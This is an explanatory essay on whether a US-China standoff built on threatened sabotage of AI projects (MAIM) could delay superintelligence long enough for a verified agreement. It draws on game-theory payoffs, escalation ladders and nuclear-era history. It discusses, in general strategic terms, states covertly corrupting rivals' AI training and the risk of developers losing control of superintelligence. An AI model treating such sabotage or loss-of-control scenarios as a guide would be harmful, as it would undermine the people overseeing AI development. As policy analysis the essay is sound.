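# Could a stalemate between great powers buy time for a global agreement on advanced AI?

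## What does it mean for a stalemate to buy time?

Superintelligence is a hypothetical artificial intelligence (AI) that would be far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The United States and China lead AI development, and many people in American politics and business describe them as racing towards superintelligence. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) report in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that this description has taken hold in the United States, but that China does not yet appear bent on such a race.

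*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, March 2025) argued that each power could sabotage the other's most threatening AI projects, an arrangement it named Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The paper said this might lead to "a stalemate that postpones the emergence of superintelligence". Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer.

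A stalemate buys time if it delays a dangerous event long enough for slower work to finish. That work is mainly diplomatic. Two governments that distrust each other would have to agree on limits and on ways to check that both sides keep to them. Engineers could also use the delay to find better ways to keep AI systems under control.

### The argument in steps

Most of the reasoning comes from the 2025 paper by Hendrycks and his co-authors. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, adds more about how the standoff could lead to cooperation. The steps of the argument, in order, are as follows.

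1. Rivals fear that one of them will reach superintelligence first. Its sole owner might overwhelm everyone else, perhaps even by finding a way to disable their nuclear forces. The owner might also lose control of it, which would endanger every country.
2. Each rival can stop the other. The most advanced AI projects depend on enormous data centres that are hard to hide or bury, and on companies whose networks foreign spies can enter. An attacker could corrupt the software, cut the power or, at the extreme, fire missiles.
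3. Neither side gains by racing, because each expects the other to wreck its project before it pays off.
4. Development slows at the most dangerous edge, while everyday AI services carry on.
5. The two sides use the delay to negotiate. A government that wants the benefits of more capable AI has a reason to accept inspections, since inspections make an attack on its data centres less likely.
6. An agreement with checks takes over from spying and sabotage as the main restraint.

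Even under an agreement, Hendrycks and Khoja would keep the threat of sabotage in reserve, to use against a country that breaks the rules. The original paper also does not propose a permanent ban. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine that states, once richer and on better terms, might bargain over who gets what and then develop superintelligence slowly under joint supervision.

Step 3 turns a race into a stalemate, as a simple numerical example helps to show. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) scores the possible outcomes in arbitrary units. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI about as good as the most competent humans at most cognitive tasks; superintelligence is well beyond that.) If neither country races, each gets 3. If both race, each gets 1. Suppose that a country racing alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. Each country then does better by racing,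 whatever the other does, since 4 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0.

The two authors think 4 is too high and lower it to 3, because rivals could thwart a lone racer and a racer in a hurry could lose control of its own AI. Racing against a country that holds back is then no better than holding back too. If the threat of sabotage pushes the figure below 3, holding back becomes the better choice, provided the other side also holds back. A country that expects its rival to race would still race, because racing would give it 1 and holding back would give it 0. This is a trust dilemma, in which both countries prefer mutual restraint but each abandons it if it expects the other to. The numbers are invented, and only their order matters. To favor restraint, the threat of sabotage has to make a solo bid for superintelligence worth less than mutual restraint.

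### The vocabulary of deterrence

The word "superintelligence" has become ambiguous. President Trump dislikes the term AI, and the White House now writes "super intelligence", or SI, for AI of any kind. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes both governments on the same September announcement. The American text refers to a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", and the Chinese text to a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Strategists still use the word in its narrower sense of a system far beyond human ability.

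The route to superintelligence that most worries Hendrycks and colleagues is an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do all the research and design their own successors. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does first-rate research at 100 times human speed. Even if the copies sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of development would take a year. A lead of a few months, which a rival can tolerate today, might then grow too large to close.

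Deterrence discourages an act by shaping what the other side expects to follow from it. Deterrence by punishment threatens to harm the actor afterwards, as when a nuclear state promises to retaliate against an attacker's cities. Deterrence by denial makes the act likely to fail. Swan's book review *Traditional Deterrence, Contemporary Insecurity* gives the example of a car owner who fits an anti-theft device and leaves nothing valuable on the seat, so that thieves look elsewhere.

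Sabotage of an AI project works mostly by denial, meaning that the builder gives up because the project would fail. The builder can use denial too. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist Karl Mueller lists hardening and concealment among the ways a data centre's owner can discourage an attack. Enough of either would end the stalemate, because the rival could no longer stop the project.

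In the nuclear case, a second-strike capability is a force that can survive an attack and hit back. The standard example is missile submarines hidden at sea. When both sides have this capability, whoever attacks first still faces destruction in return, a condition called mutual assured destruction (MAD).

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) expresses the logic as a formula. Let π be the chance that a first strike destroys the enemy's arsenal, V the value of winning, D the damage from retaliation if the strike fails, and I the cost of acting. An attack breaks even when πV − (1 − π)D − I = 0, so the prize has to be worth at least

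V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π.

If D is 100 and I is 1, the prize must be worth 102 when the chance of success, π, is one in two, and 1,920 when it is one in twenty. As second-strike forces become more secure, π falls towards zero and no realistic prize is large enough, so waiting is safe and both sides wait.

According to that paper, an AGI race has no equivalent. The winner dominates in every field, and the loser has nothing left to retaliate with. If the winner loses control of its AI, the loser suffers anyway. That makes waiting dangerous. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, concludes that the advantage of moving first turns the stalemate into a race, tempting each side to launch an unsafe system before the other does.

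Hendrycks and Khoja reply that their scheme never relied on retaliation, because the saboteur acts before the rival finishes. This answers the objection well enough, but the scheme then depends on the second-placed country detecting the project and disabling it in time. Rendall and colleagues doubt that either country would go to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless, though they think war would be more likely if an intelligence recursion were plainly under way.

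The loser may also be less helpless than this suggests. James Fearon, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that AGI is unlikely to let a country reliably disarm a well-prepared nuclear power. The attacker could never test its plan in real conditions, and the defender could respond with decoys and other ways of delivering its weapons. If Fearon is right, coming second is less terrible than step 1 assumes, so there is less reason to race or to sabotage a rival. But Mueller's caution applies here too, because leaders act on what they believe about the technology. A mistaken fear of being disarmed could push them to race or sabotage as strongly as a justified one.

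A red line is an announced or understood threshold that would bring a response if crossed. It can be vague. For example, American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, but have not specified how destructive it would have to be. For AI, Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing the line at an intelligence recursion, in which a huge fleet of AIs builds the next generation with no humans doing the research.

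Verification is how one party checks that another is keeping an agreement, for example by sending inspectors to count the chips in a data centre. It does not include punishing a party that cheats, which is called enforcement.

### Stalemate, pause and agreement

People who discuss AI rivalry often treat these three as the same thing. The negotiation scholar William Zartman, whom Burgess and Burgess quote, defines a stalemate as "a situation in which neither side can win". The term describes what the two sides can achieve, so both may still be spending heavily and trying hard.

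In a pause, both powers have stopped advancing their most capable systems. If only one stops, it is exposed. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) gives an illustrative case in which the follower starts six months behind and gets about four-fifths of its early progress from ideas that spread from the leader. Fewer ideas spread as the gap closes, so a leader that halts has 12 months, rather than six, before the follower catches up.

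An agreement binds both sides to stated limits and lets each check the other. For example, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would cap the amount of computation used to train an AI system. Because the parties do not trust each other, it would also track AI chips to verify the cap. Two countries could instead agree to let development continue without a pause and require safety tests along the way.

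Talks fall short of all this. The dialogue that Washington and Beijing announced in September 2026 commits them to exchange views on risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the meeting included this agreement. An oral understanding without inspectors may have some value, but neither side can check whether the other is complying.

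Stalled diplomacy is another kind of stalemate, but it buys no time if one country can still win the race while negotiators are stuck. Chatham House, a British think tank, describes a deadlock over AI rules in which the United States sees no reason to constrain its own industry and China cannot accept outsiders examining its confidential models.

### Why a stalemate needs no treaty, and why it cannot replace one

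A stalemate can arise without a signed agreement because states can create it separately. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that spying on foreign AI projects and preparing attacks on foreign data centres are ordinary duties of intelligence agencies and cyber commands. Both sides must, however, recognise that each is vulnerable. Hendrycks and colleagues think this recognition could be stabilising by itself. Hendrycks and Khoja are more guarded in their later essay, where they write that minimal versions of the scheme need no new treaty, but the more stable versions include verification and enforcement.

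In a stalemate, neither country has promised anything. Either may try to break out when it thinks it can succeed, and each has to guess from intelligence reports whether the other is already trying. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a case in which a government wrongly concludes that its rival is training the most advanced AI yet in a particular data centre, and considers firing missiles at the building. Inspectors could have shown that the data centre was running something harmless.

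A stalemate also weakens over time. As chips improve and programmers learn to get the same results from less computation, AI developers will eventually no longer need the giant data centres that make good targets. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore expect deterrence to slow AI but not stop it permanently. Hendrycks and colleagues agree that the standoff is "not meant to persist for decades".

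A treaty without a stalemate behind it also has a weakness. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a voluntary moratorium would fail because each side would fear the other's secret work and continue its own. In their view, the threat behind a stalemate gives rivals a reason to bargain and a way to punish cheating, while a treaty gives them information that the threat does not.

Research on how wars end offers some support for the idea that deadlock can start talks. Henry Kissinger, quoted in USIP's *Timing Mediation Initiatives*, called stalemate "the most propitious condition for settlement". According to Pruitt (2015), negotiation begins only when the parties are in a deadlock that hurts them and that they cannot escape by escalating, and when both also see a possible way out. Even then, it may not begin. The theory fits AI imperfectly, because a war kills people and drains money every day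 it continues, while a standoff over superintelligence mainly keeps both sides from gaining something they have never had. The pressure to talk could therefore be much weaker.

*Ripeness revisited* (Zartman, 2007) argues that the pressure of the stalemate must also continue after negotiations begin. If one country finds a way to protect its data centres halfway through the talks, it no longer has a reason to make concessions.

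### Two lengths of time

The argument therefore depends on two lengths of time. The first is how long an agreement takes, from the first serious talks until inspectors can check compliance. The second is how long a stalemate lasts, from when both sides recognise that they can stop each other until one of them breaks out or attacks.

A stalemate has to last as long as it takes to reach an agreement, plus any delay before talks begin. If a stalemate lasts four years and an agreement takes three, starting talks two years in would produce the agreement a year too late.

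Each quantity can also change the other. Early inspections might prolong a stalemate by easing suspicion, and a rumour of a hidden data centre might cut it short. Gan shows that time keeps running out even during a verified pause, because the stock of chips keeps growing and a country that cheats later can advance faster. In the illustrative case, the follower's catch-up time drops from 12 months to under six after two years. The following sections estimate both quantities.

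## How would the threat of sabotage slow a race and lead to talks?

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote partly against that idea. They pictured the project as a compound in the American desert, full of AI chips and top researchers, a large share of whom would have to be Chinese nationals. The compound would be visible to satellites and within reach of missiles, and China would have no reason to wait for the project to finish.

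MAIM is the paper's account of what China would do instead, and of how both countries could make the resulting standoff safer. It is one part of a larger strategy that also calls for states to keep AI chips and dangerous models away from terrorists, and to use AI to strengthen their own economies and armed forces.

### Why large AI projects are exposed

Nobody can currently defend a data centre on the surface from hypersonic missiles, so a government might build one deep underground. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that this would make construction take three to five times as long, adding several years, and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Cooling a giant supercomputer underground would be hard, and enlarging the site later to hold ten times as many chips would be harder still. A rival could also attack during the long construction, and being underground would not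 protect the site from hackers or a disloyal employee.

Hendrycks and Khoja add that the supply chains for the best AI hardware are fragile enough for a powerful state to block them for months or years. In 2025 they described security at most AI companies as "remarkably lax". A country could fix these weaknesses, but only with time and money it would otherwise spend on AI, so a racer that protects its project falls behind one that does not. This trade-off is a good reason to expect projects to stay exposed for a while, though a country with a comfortable lead might end its exposure by giving up some of that lead to protect its project.

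### The escalation ladder

An escalation ladder ranks hostile acts from mild to severe. The paper's example, in general terms, has five rungs:

1. Espionage, to learn what the rival is building.
2. Covert sabotage, which quietly spoils the work so that the AI turns out worse than its makers expected.
3. Open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply.
4. Physical attacks on the same targets.
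5. Wider hostilities, including threats against things that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary. They want states to improve their cyber weapons so that leaders have an option short of missiles. They also want each side to know in advance how the other would escalate, because a government that mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a war may respond as if it were one. Hendrycks and Khoja write that if all other communication fails, a state can use a mild attack to tell its rival that the rival has crossed a line.

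### How the threat differs from nuclear deterrence

MAD depends on retaliation, whereas MAIM depends on stopping a project in time, so the builder does not have to know who would attack. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that a government has reason to hold back if it expects sabotage, even if it could never prove who did it. The saboteur might be a third country. Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, suggests that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American AI, because it has no other way to compete. An understanding between Washington and Beijing would therefore not remove the threat for either.

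A single nuclear exchange would mean that MAD had failed, whereas MAIM could hold through years of small acts of sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the threat would be useful even against a country determined to race, because that country would have to spend heavily on protection and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. This makes MAIM more robust, but its success would be hard to recognise, because a standoff with regular sabotage looks much like a low-level conflict.

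Hendrycks and colleagues describe MAIM as a shared vulnerability on top of MAD, so anyone who attacks a data centre still has to consider the owner's nuclear forces.

### Is this already the default?

Hendrycks and colleagues call MAIM "the default regime", but their wording varies on whether it already exists. The abstract says MAIM already describes the position of the AI superpowers. The executive summary says the superpowers are approaching it, and an answer in the appendix says it "may soon exist".

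The variation probably reflects two different claims. One is that rivals can already damage each other's AI projects, which is plausible. The other is that fear of such damage already restrains them. This second claim requires governments to know that their projects are exposed and to believe that a rival would act. Otherwise, they may keep racing even if their data centres are easy to attack.

Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, separates a descriptive version of MAIM, which predicts how states will behave, from a normative version, which recommends the standoff as the safest likely path. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.) He breaks the prediction into three premises, for the case in which the United States leads and China threatens sabotage, and gives his own probability for each:

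1. China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70%). He means that the Communist Party would fall or that China would cease to be a great power.
2. If so, China will act against American AI projects and delay them by at least six months (about 60%).
3. If both of these hold, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war (about 60%).

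Multiplying these probabilities gives 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 25%. That is low for something that is supposed to happen by default, though the inputs are one analyst's guesses and the roles of the two countries could be reversed.

His figures also imply a 17% chance that the delay comes during an open confrontation, which is a poor setting for negotiating inspections. The chance that China both feels threatened and sets American AI back by six months is 0.7 × 0.6, or 42%. That includes a 25% chance that the United States backs down and a 17% chance that it does not.

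Each premise faces serious objections. Many influential people in China doubt that today's methods will lead to superintelligence, so Beijing might become alarmed too late. It might also expect to catch up quickly, perhaps by stealing American models. The United States could expand its projects in steps that are each too small to provoke an attack, although Delaney notes that uncertainty about which step would provoke one can still deter it. As for backing down, he thinks that the American public cares more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominance, but that hawks might treat any concession as weakness.

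He also observes that if China sabotaged American projects while racing ahead with its own, the United States would probably escalate. It would be readier to slow down if China accepted limits too. On this view, the threat works best when it comes with an offer of mutual restraint, so the country making it must also be willing to negotiate.

The claim that the standoff is desirable needs a separate argument from the prediction that it will arise. Someone could agree that China would resort to sabotage but want the United States to fortify its data centres and threaten severe retaliation, or doubt that the standoff will arise by itself but want governments to create it. Hendrycks and colleagues deny that they are calling for attacks, and compare their work to Cold War analysis of mutual assured destruction. Delaney thinks that reasonable people will judge the standoff differently, depending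 on how bad they think a nuclear war would be, how likely researchers are to make superintelligence safe with and without extra time, and how they value a future shared with China against one that America dominates.

### Keeping the standoff stable

Hendrycks and colleagues are at least partly in the second camp, since they want governments to maintain the standoff deliberately. Nuclear rivals limited their missile defences in the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty so that both would stay vulnerable. AI powers could similarly agree not to fortify their largest data centres, because even a rumour of fortification might convince a rival that time was running out. They could also build those data centres far from cities, to spare civilians if an attack came, and stop smugglers from supplying chips to governments or groups that deterrence might not restrain.

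The measures on secrecy are more awkward because they involve deliberately limiting security. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that AI companies protect their models against well-financed terrorists, but not well enough to defeat the best state hackers. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a survey of strategies from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Barnett and Scher (2025) likewise write that security has to be strong enough to keep models from private groups, yet weak enough for states to observe and sabotage one another. Delaney accordingly lists not pursuing the highest level of cybersecurity among the policies that suit supporters of MAIM.

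A government that followed this advice would be asking its companies to remain open to foreign spies. This policy is hard to defend in public, and it would let a rival steal models as well as damage them. Theft might calm the standoff by keeping the two countries' AI capabilities similar, but it would also make the leading country more eager to fix its security weaknesses.

### A game with a chance of sabotage

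The scores that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum gave to racing and restraint leave out how likely sabotage is to succeed, so here is a slightly fuller game that includes it. Two countries each choose to race or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 3. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, the other stops it by sabotage with probability q. The racer then gets 1, because it has wasted its effort, and the other country gets 2. If the racer isn't stopped, it gets 4 and the other country gets 0.

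A lone racer's expected payoff is therefore 4(1 − q) + 1q = 4 − 3q, and the expected payoff of the country that holds back is 2q. In each cell below, country A's payoff comes first.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 2q, 4 − 3q |
| A races | 4 − 3q, 2q | 2, 2 |

Suppose A is sure that B will hold back. Racing is then better for A than restraint only if 4 − 3q is greater than 3, which means that q is less than 1/3. Sabotage therefore does not have to be very reliable to give A a reason to hold back too, and a success rate of two in five is enough.

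Suppose A is sure that B will race. A gets 2q if it holds back and 2 if it races, so racing is better whenever q is below 1. Unless sabotage is certain to succeed, mutual racing therefore remains an equilibrium, in which neither country gains by changing course alone.

When q is below 1/3, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does. Above 1/3, it becomes a trust dilemma, with one equilibrium in which both countries race and a better one in which both hold back. Boris Babic and Brian Wong, writing in Fortune (2026), similarly describe competition over AI as a stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag only together, but each can catch a rabbit alone, so a hunter who doubts his partner goes after the rabbit.

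The amount of trust a country needs depends on q. If A thinks that B will hold back with probability p, restraint is the better bet when

p > 2(1 − q) / (1 + q).

A has to be about 86% confident that B will show restraint when q = 0.4, 50% confident when q = 0.6, and only 22% confident when q = 0.8. A credible threat of sabotage therefore makes restraint less risky, but A still needs some other reason to trust B.

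Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, arrived at the trust dilemma through a different argument, three months before the MAIM paper. They accept, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would bring decisive military power and that states are rational and well informed. They argue that under those assumptions, a race would be so dangerous that both sides should prefer mutual restraint. A state that raced might provoke a war or lose control of its AI. Even if it won, the few people in charge of the system could overthrow their country's democracy.

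In the game above, these dangers lower the value of racing without changing q. Suppose q is 0.6 and the value of mutual racing falls from 2 to 1.5. The confidence that A needs then drops from 50% to about 27%. If the value falls to 1, A does better by holding back even if its rival races, because the chance of stopping the rival is worth more than joining in. Persuading leaders that a race is dangerous could thus have some of the same effect as improving sabotage.

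But a country that fears the technology will still race if it fears its rival more. Katzke and Futerman imagine that the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds it. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build it. It considers the two outcomes equally disastrous, so it races, although it knows that racing might kill everyone. If inspectors could convincingly reduce the chance of China building superintelligence to below 10%, the United States would hold back.

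That is why Katzke and Futerman emphasise verification, which changes what each country expects the other to do but leaves the payoffs alone. They doubt that any promise between states could change the payoffs when survival is at stake. Sabotage can change them, so the threat of it would serve a different purpose from inspections. Katzke and Futerman argue that even far from perfect verification could support an agreement, because the required confidence is always less than certainty.

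Martin and Kelly (2026) argued in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on the most advanced AI is the rational choice for each state. With the payoffs used here, this holds if sabotage succeeds more than a third of the time and each state expects the other to hold back too.

### What the game leaves out

Whether the threat deters racing depends heavily on the payoff of 1 for a racer whose project is stopped. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American policy research organisation, object that a country which halts its own project loses about as much as one whose project a rival destroys. Hendrycks and Khoja quote this criticism in their reply. In the game, this would make a stopped racer no worse off than a country that held back all along, so its payoff would rise from 1 to 3. A lone racer could then expect 4 − q, which is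 more than 3 unless sabotage is certain to succeed, so the threat would deter nobody.

The truth is probably in between. Enormous data centres are expensive, and a country whose rivals keep attacking it also has to pay for protection and risks worse. If a stopped racer gets 2, sabotage has to succeed more than half the time. Hendrycks and Khoja answer the objection mainly by citing the costs of protection and the stronger measures that rivals could justify against a country that refused to negotiate at all. Their reply is reasonable, but it means that interrupting a project may not be enough. The saboteur also has to leave the racer worse off for having tried, which pushes both sides further up the escalation ladder.

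The game also assumes that only a restrained country commits sabotage. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) begins with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China in which cooperation produces the most economic growth, but the dominant outcome is mutual sabotage. Repeated play and the possibility of pre-emptive strikes worsen the outcome in Root's models. Only adding shared dangers, such as losing control of the AI, could create conditions for cooperation. Mutual sabotage would delay AI, but two governments that are constantly damaging each other's industries may not be willing to talk.

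RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* models rivals that, until AGI arrives, repeatedly choose whether to comply, race openly or cheat in secret. Early on, a country caught cheating could face years of punishment. As both sides come to believe that AGI is close, less time remains for punishment, so the risk of detection deters much less. Fear of a shared catastrophe still deters some cheating, but does little to stop a country that mainly wants to reach AGI first. An agreement therefore also needs to take effect well before AGI arrives, which shortens the useful part of any stalemate.

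### From threat to treaty

The owner of a data centre would accept inspections to avoid an attack, and its rivals would get more reliable information than their spies' guesses. Hendrycks and colleagues compare such inspections to the Open Skies Treaty, under which states allowed unarmed surveillance flights to show that they were not hiding missile deployments.

They also list what each side can do alone and what the two could do together. An off switch here means the equipment, laws and institutions needed to halt AI development on demand.

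| | One state alone | States together |
|---|---|---|
| Find out about a project | Espionage | Verification |
| Stop a project | Sabotage | Joint off switch |

Diplomacy would move the two countries from the left of this table to the right, with the methods on the left kept in reserve.

Inspections can reveal too much, however. Katzke and Futerman draw on research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because states struggle to prove compliance without exposing military secrets. The threat of sabotage gives the owner of a data centre more reason to prove its innocence, but it also means that an inspector's report could help somebody plan an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI could examine the code on site and report only whether the facility complies, though they call this idea speculative. Katzke and Futerman are less worried, because satellites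 can already see the largest data centres and a project to build superintelligence would be fairly easy to distinguish from most civilian AI.

RAND argues that a state cannot prove its compliance to a rival if it does not know what its own AI industry is doing. This is a particular problem for the United States, where private companies make many of the key decisions. RAND recommends registers of computing power, licences, audits and incident reports, and regards them as part of national security. In its model, the more reluctant country limits how feasible restraint is, so regulating one country's industry well is not enough.

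Inspections make limits easier to enforce. Hendrycks and Khoja expect them to let states agree on red lines that come earlier than an intelligence recursion and leave wider safety margins. They doubt that states would rush to set up inspections "without a strong cause", which the threat of sabotage provides. They call this process an "organic pathway toward cooperation".

Moving from threats of sabotage to talks is harder than the word "organic" suggests. A government under threat can open its data centres to inspectors, but it can also hide or fortify them. The argument works as long as openness is the cheaper way to be safe, so the cost of burying a supercomputer matters to diplomats. Even if both governments want inspections, they may disagree for years about who inspects what.

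### What the delay would be for

The MAIM paper says the standoff is not meant to "serve as an indefinite stalemate". Hendrycks and Khoja later wrote that it is meant to forestall dangerous AI projects, and the conflict they would cause, "for some years", until states could move to a form of deterrence they can verify.

The planned way out of the stalemate is for the powers to develop superintelligence under joint supervision, which would require a détente. Hendrycks and colleagues think a détente could develop as ordinary AI makes both countries richer and their leaders see more to gain from trade. The powers would then run an intelligence recursion, and people would have to inspect the work along the way. The researchers expect these inspections to slow the recursion greatly.

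The paper also proposes that the builders of superintelligence accept only a very low risk, close to the limit set for the first atomic test. Some Manhattan Project scientists feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and the physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable chance at three in a million. The paper describes the exit from the stalemate in a few sentences, without dates, and a standard this strict could keep the powers waiting long after they had become friendly.

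Barnett and Scher are more doubtful about the standoff but agree that states should use it to reach something else. Their survey compares four scenarios. In "Threat of Sabotage", rivals slow each other's AI by threatening to interfere, much as in MAIM. In "Light-Touch", companies continue with little government control, roughly as they do now. In "US National Project", the American government races for control of advanced AI. In "Off Switch and Halt", which they favour, countries jointly build the means to stop dangerous development and eventually use them. They rate the risks as follows, where lock-in means the world gets stuck with a harmful regime or set of values.

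| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

On these ratings, moving from today's approach to a sabotage standoff would make misuse and loss of control less likely but war more likely. The added risk of war grows the longer the delay lasts without an agreement. The ratings are the authors' judgements, and the authors say that thinking about the sabotage scenario is still at an early stage. One question they leave open is how countries would get from mutual threats to an off switch. They suggest credible promises of non-aggression and arrangements to share the benefits of AI.

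They also think that making superintelligence safe might take decades of research, far longer than the "some years" that Hendrycks and Khoja hope for. But a stalemate would only have to last until the off switch worked and both countries were willing to use it.

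## How did nuclear rivals get from monopoly to negotiated limits, and how long did it take?

The United States exploded the first atomic bomb in July 1945. Almost 27 years later, in May 1972, it and the Soviet Union signed the first agreement to limit both countries' long-range nuclear weapons. Hopes that a stalemate can buy time for an agreement on AI rest heavily on this period, when two hostile powers that could not safely defeat each other eventually negotiated. If balance produced the limits, there should have been no agreements while one side was far ahead, and agreements should have followed once the two were level. The history only partly fits this pattern.

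### The American monopoly and the Baruch Plan

From August 1945 to August 1949, only the United States had atomic bombs. According to declassified American figures, it had just nine in 1946 and about 50 in 1948. The Soviet Union had none, but it had a huge army in the middle of Europe.

In March 1946 an American committee led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed a plan, written mainly by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, to prevent an arms race. As Summerscales (2026) describes in *The Race to Nonproliferation*, an international authority would own the world's uranium and thorium mines, oversee nuclear research and production, and send inspectors to look for secret bomb programmes. It would also do advanced research, because inspectors who fell behind the science might not recognise a threat.

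President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, an elder statesman, to present the plan to the United Nations, and Baruch made it tougher. Countries that broke the rules would face sanctions, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto them. The United States would begin to dismantle its bombs only once the system was in place. Baruch presented these terms on 14 June 1946. Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed that states ban atomic weapons first and set up controls afterwards. According to Nuremberg.media's *Andrei Gromyko Proposes Banning Nuclear Weapons on Behalf of the USSR* (2021), his draft gave states three months to destroy every weapon, finished or unfinished.

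Either order of steps would have left one side exposed. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would open its territory to inspectors and abandon its bomb project while America still had bombs. Under Gromyko's, America would destroy its bombs without knowing whether the Soviet Union was secretly building some. This is a commitment problem, in which a bargain fails because one side will later be strong enough to break it and cannot credibly promise not to. Baruch offered to reduce the American stockpile in stages as controls took effect, but the Soviet Union would still have had to act first.

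According to *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the bomb programme, neither side gave any ground in the next six months. Soviet documents show slightly more movement. *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, by the historian David Holloway for the Wilson Center, draws on cables between Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov. In November 1946 Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international control with special inspection bodies, after Molotov reported that the Americans were attacking the Soviet position for lacking controls. These bodies would sit within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

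Baruch's manner did not help. Time's *Atomic Age* criticized him for giving Gromyko three days to agree, and argued that a country prepared to break the treaty would probably refuse its punishment too. On 30 December, the UN's atomic energy commission adopted the plan, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Kihss, 1946, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*). But the Soviet Union could still block it in the Security Council, and the Department of Energy's *International Control* calls it a dead letter by early 1947.

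More patient diplomacy might not have saved the Baruch Plan. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented it. Gromyko concluded forty years later that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb and knew Truman would not give up his. Holloway reads the Soviet proposals mainly as an attempt to deny America any political benefit from its monopoly. The monopoly gave the Soviet Union a strong reason to catch up and the United States little reason to make concessions.

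The plan also depended on uranium being rare. By the 1950s prospectors had found so much of it that no authority could realistically have controlled all the mines. An agreement made in 1946 would therefore have needed new methods of control within about a decade.

### The argument over preventive war

A preventive attack is one made now to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. In January 1946 General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, wrote that a "ruthlessly realistic" America would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons before that country became a threat. The philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control.

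The argument continued after the first Soviet test in August 1949. A year later Francis Matthews, the Secretary of the Navy, publicly proposed starting a war "to compel cooperation for peace". The White House disowned his speech. Soon afterwards the Air Force suspended General Orvil Anderson, the head of its war college, for telling a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet bomb sites within a week.

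Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, considers American self-restraint in the late 1940s striking. Moral objections were part of the reason for it. NSC-68, the main American strategy paper of 1950, warned that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant. But it also predicted that such an attack would fail, because the Soviet army could still overrun most of Europe and Asia. In 1949 an American military study had estimated that dropping 133 atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities might kill 2.7 million people but would not make the Soviet Union surrender.

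The American nuclear monopoly is weaker evidence of restraint than it first appears, because American leaders had no easy victory available. The Soviet army in Europe deterred the United States before the Soviet Union had any nuclear weapons, which gave Stalin the time he needed to build them.

### The test ban

A ban on nuclear tests first became a serious issue because of fallout rather than the balance of forces. In March 1954 radioactive ash from an American hydrogen bomb sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and campaigns against testing spread around the world. The Soviet Union proposed a ban in May 1955 as part of a wider disarmament plan.

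By 1958 the United States had roughly 7,000 nuclear warheads and the Soviet Union fewer than 1,000. That summer, scientists from both blocs met in Geneva and concluded that a network of about 180 monitoring posts could detect most explosions. Formal talks opened on 31 October. Within days the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had stopped testing, without a treaty or inspectors.

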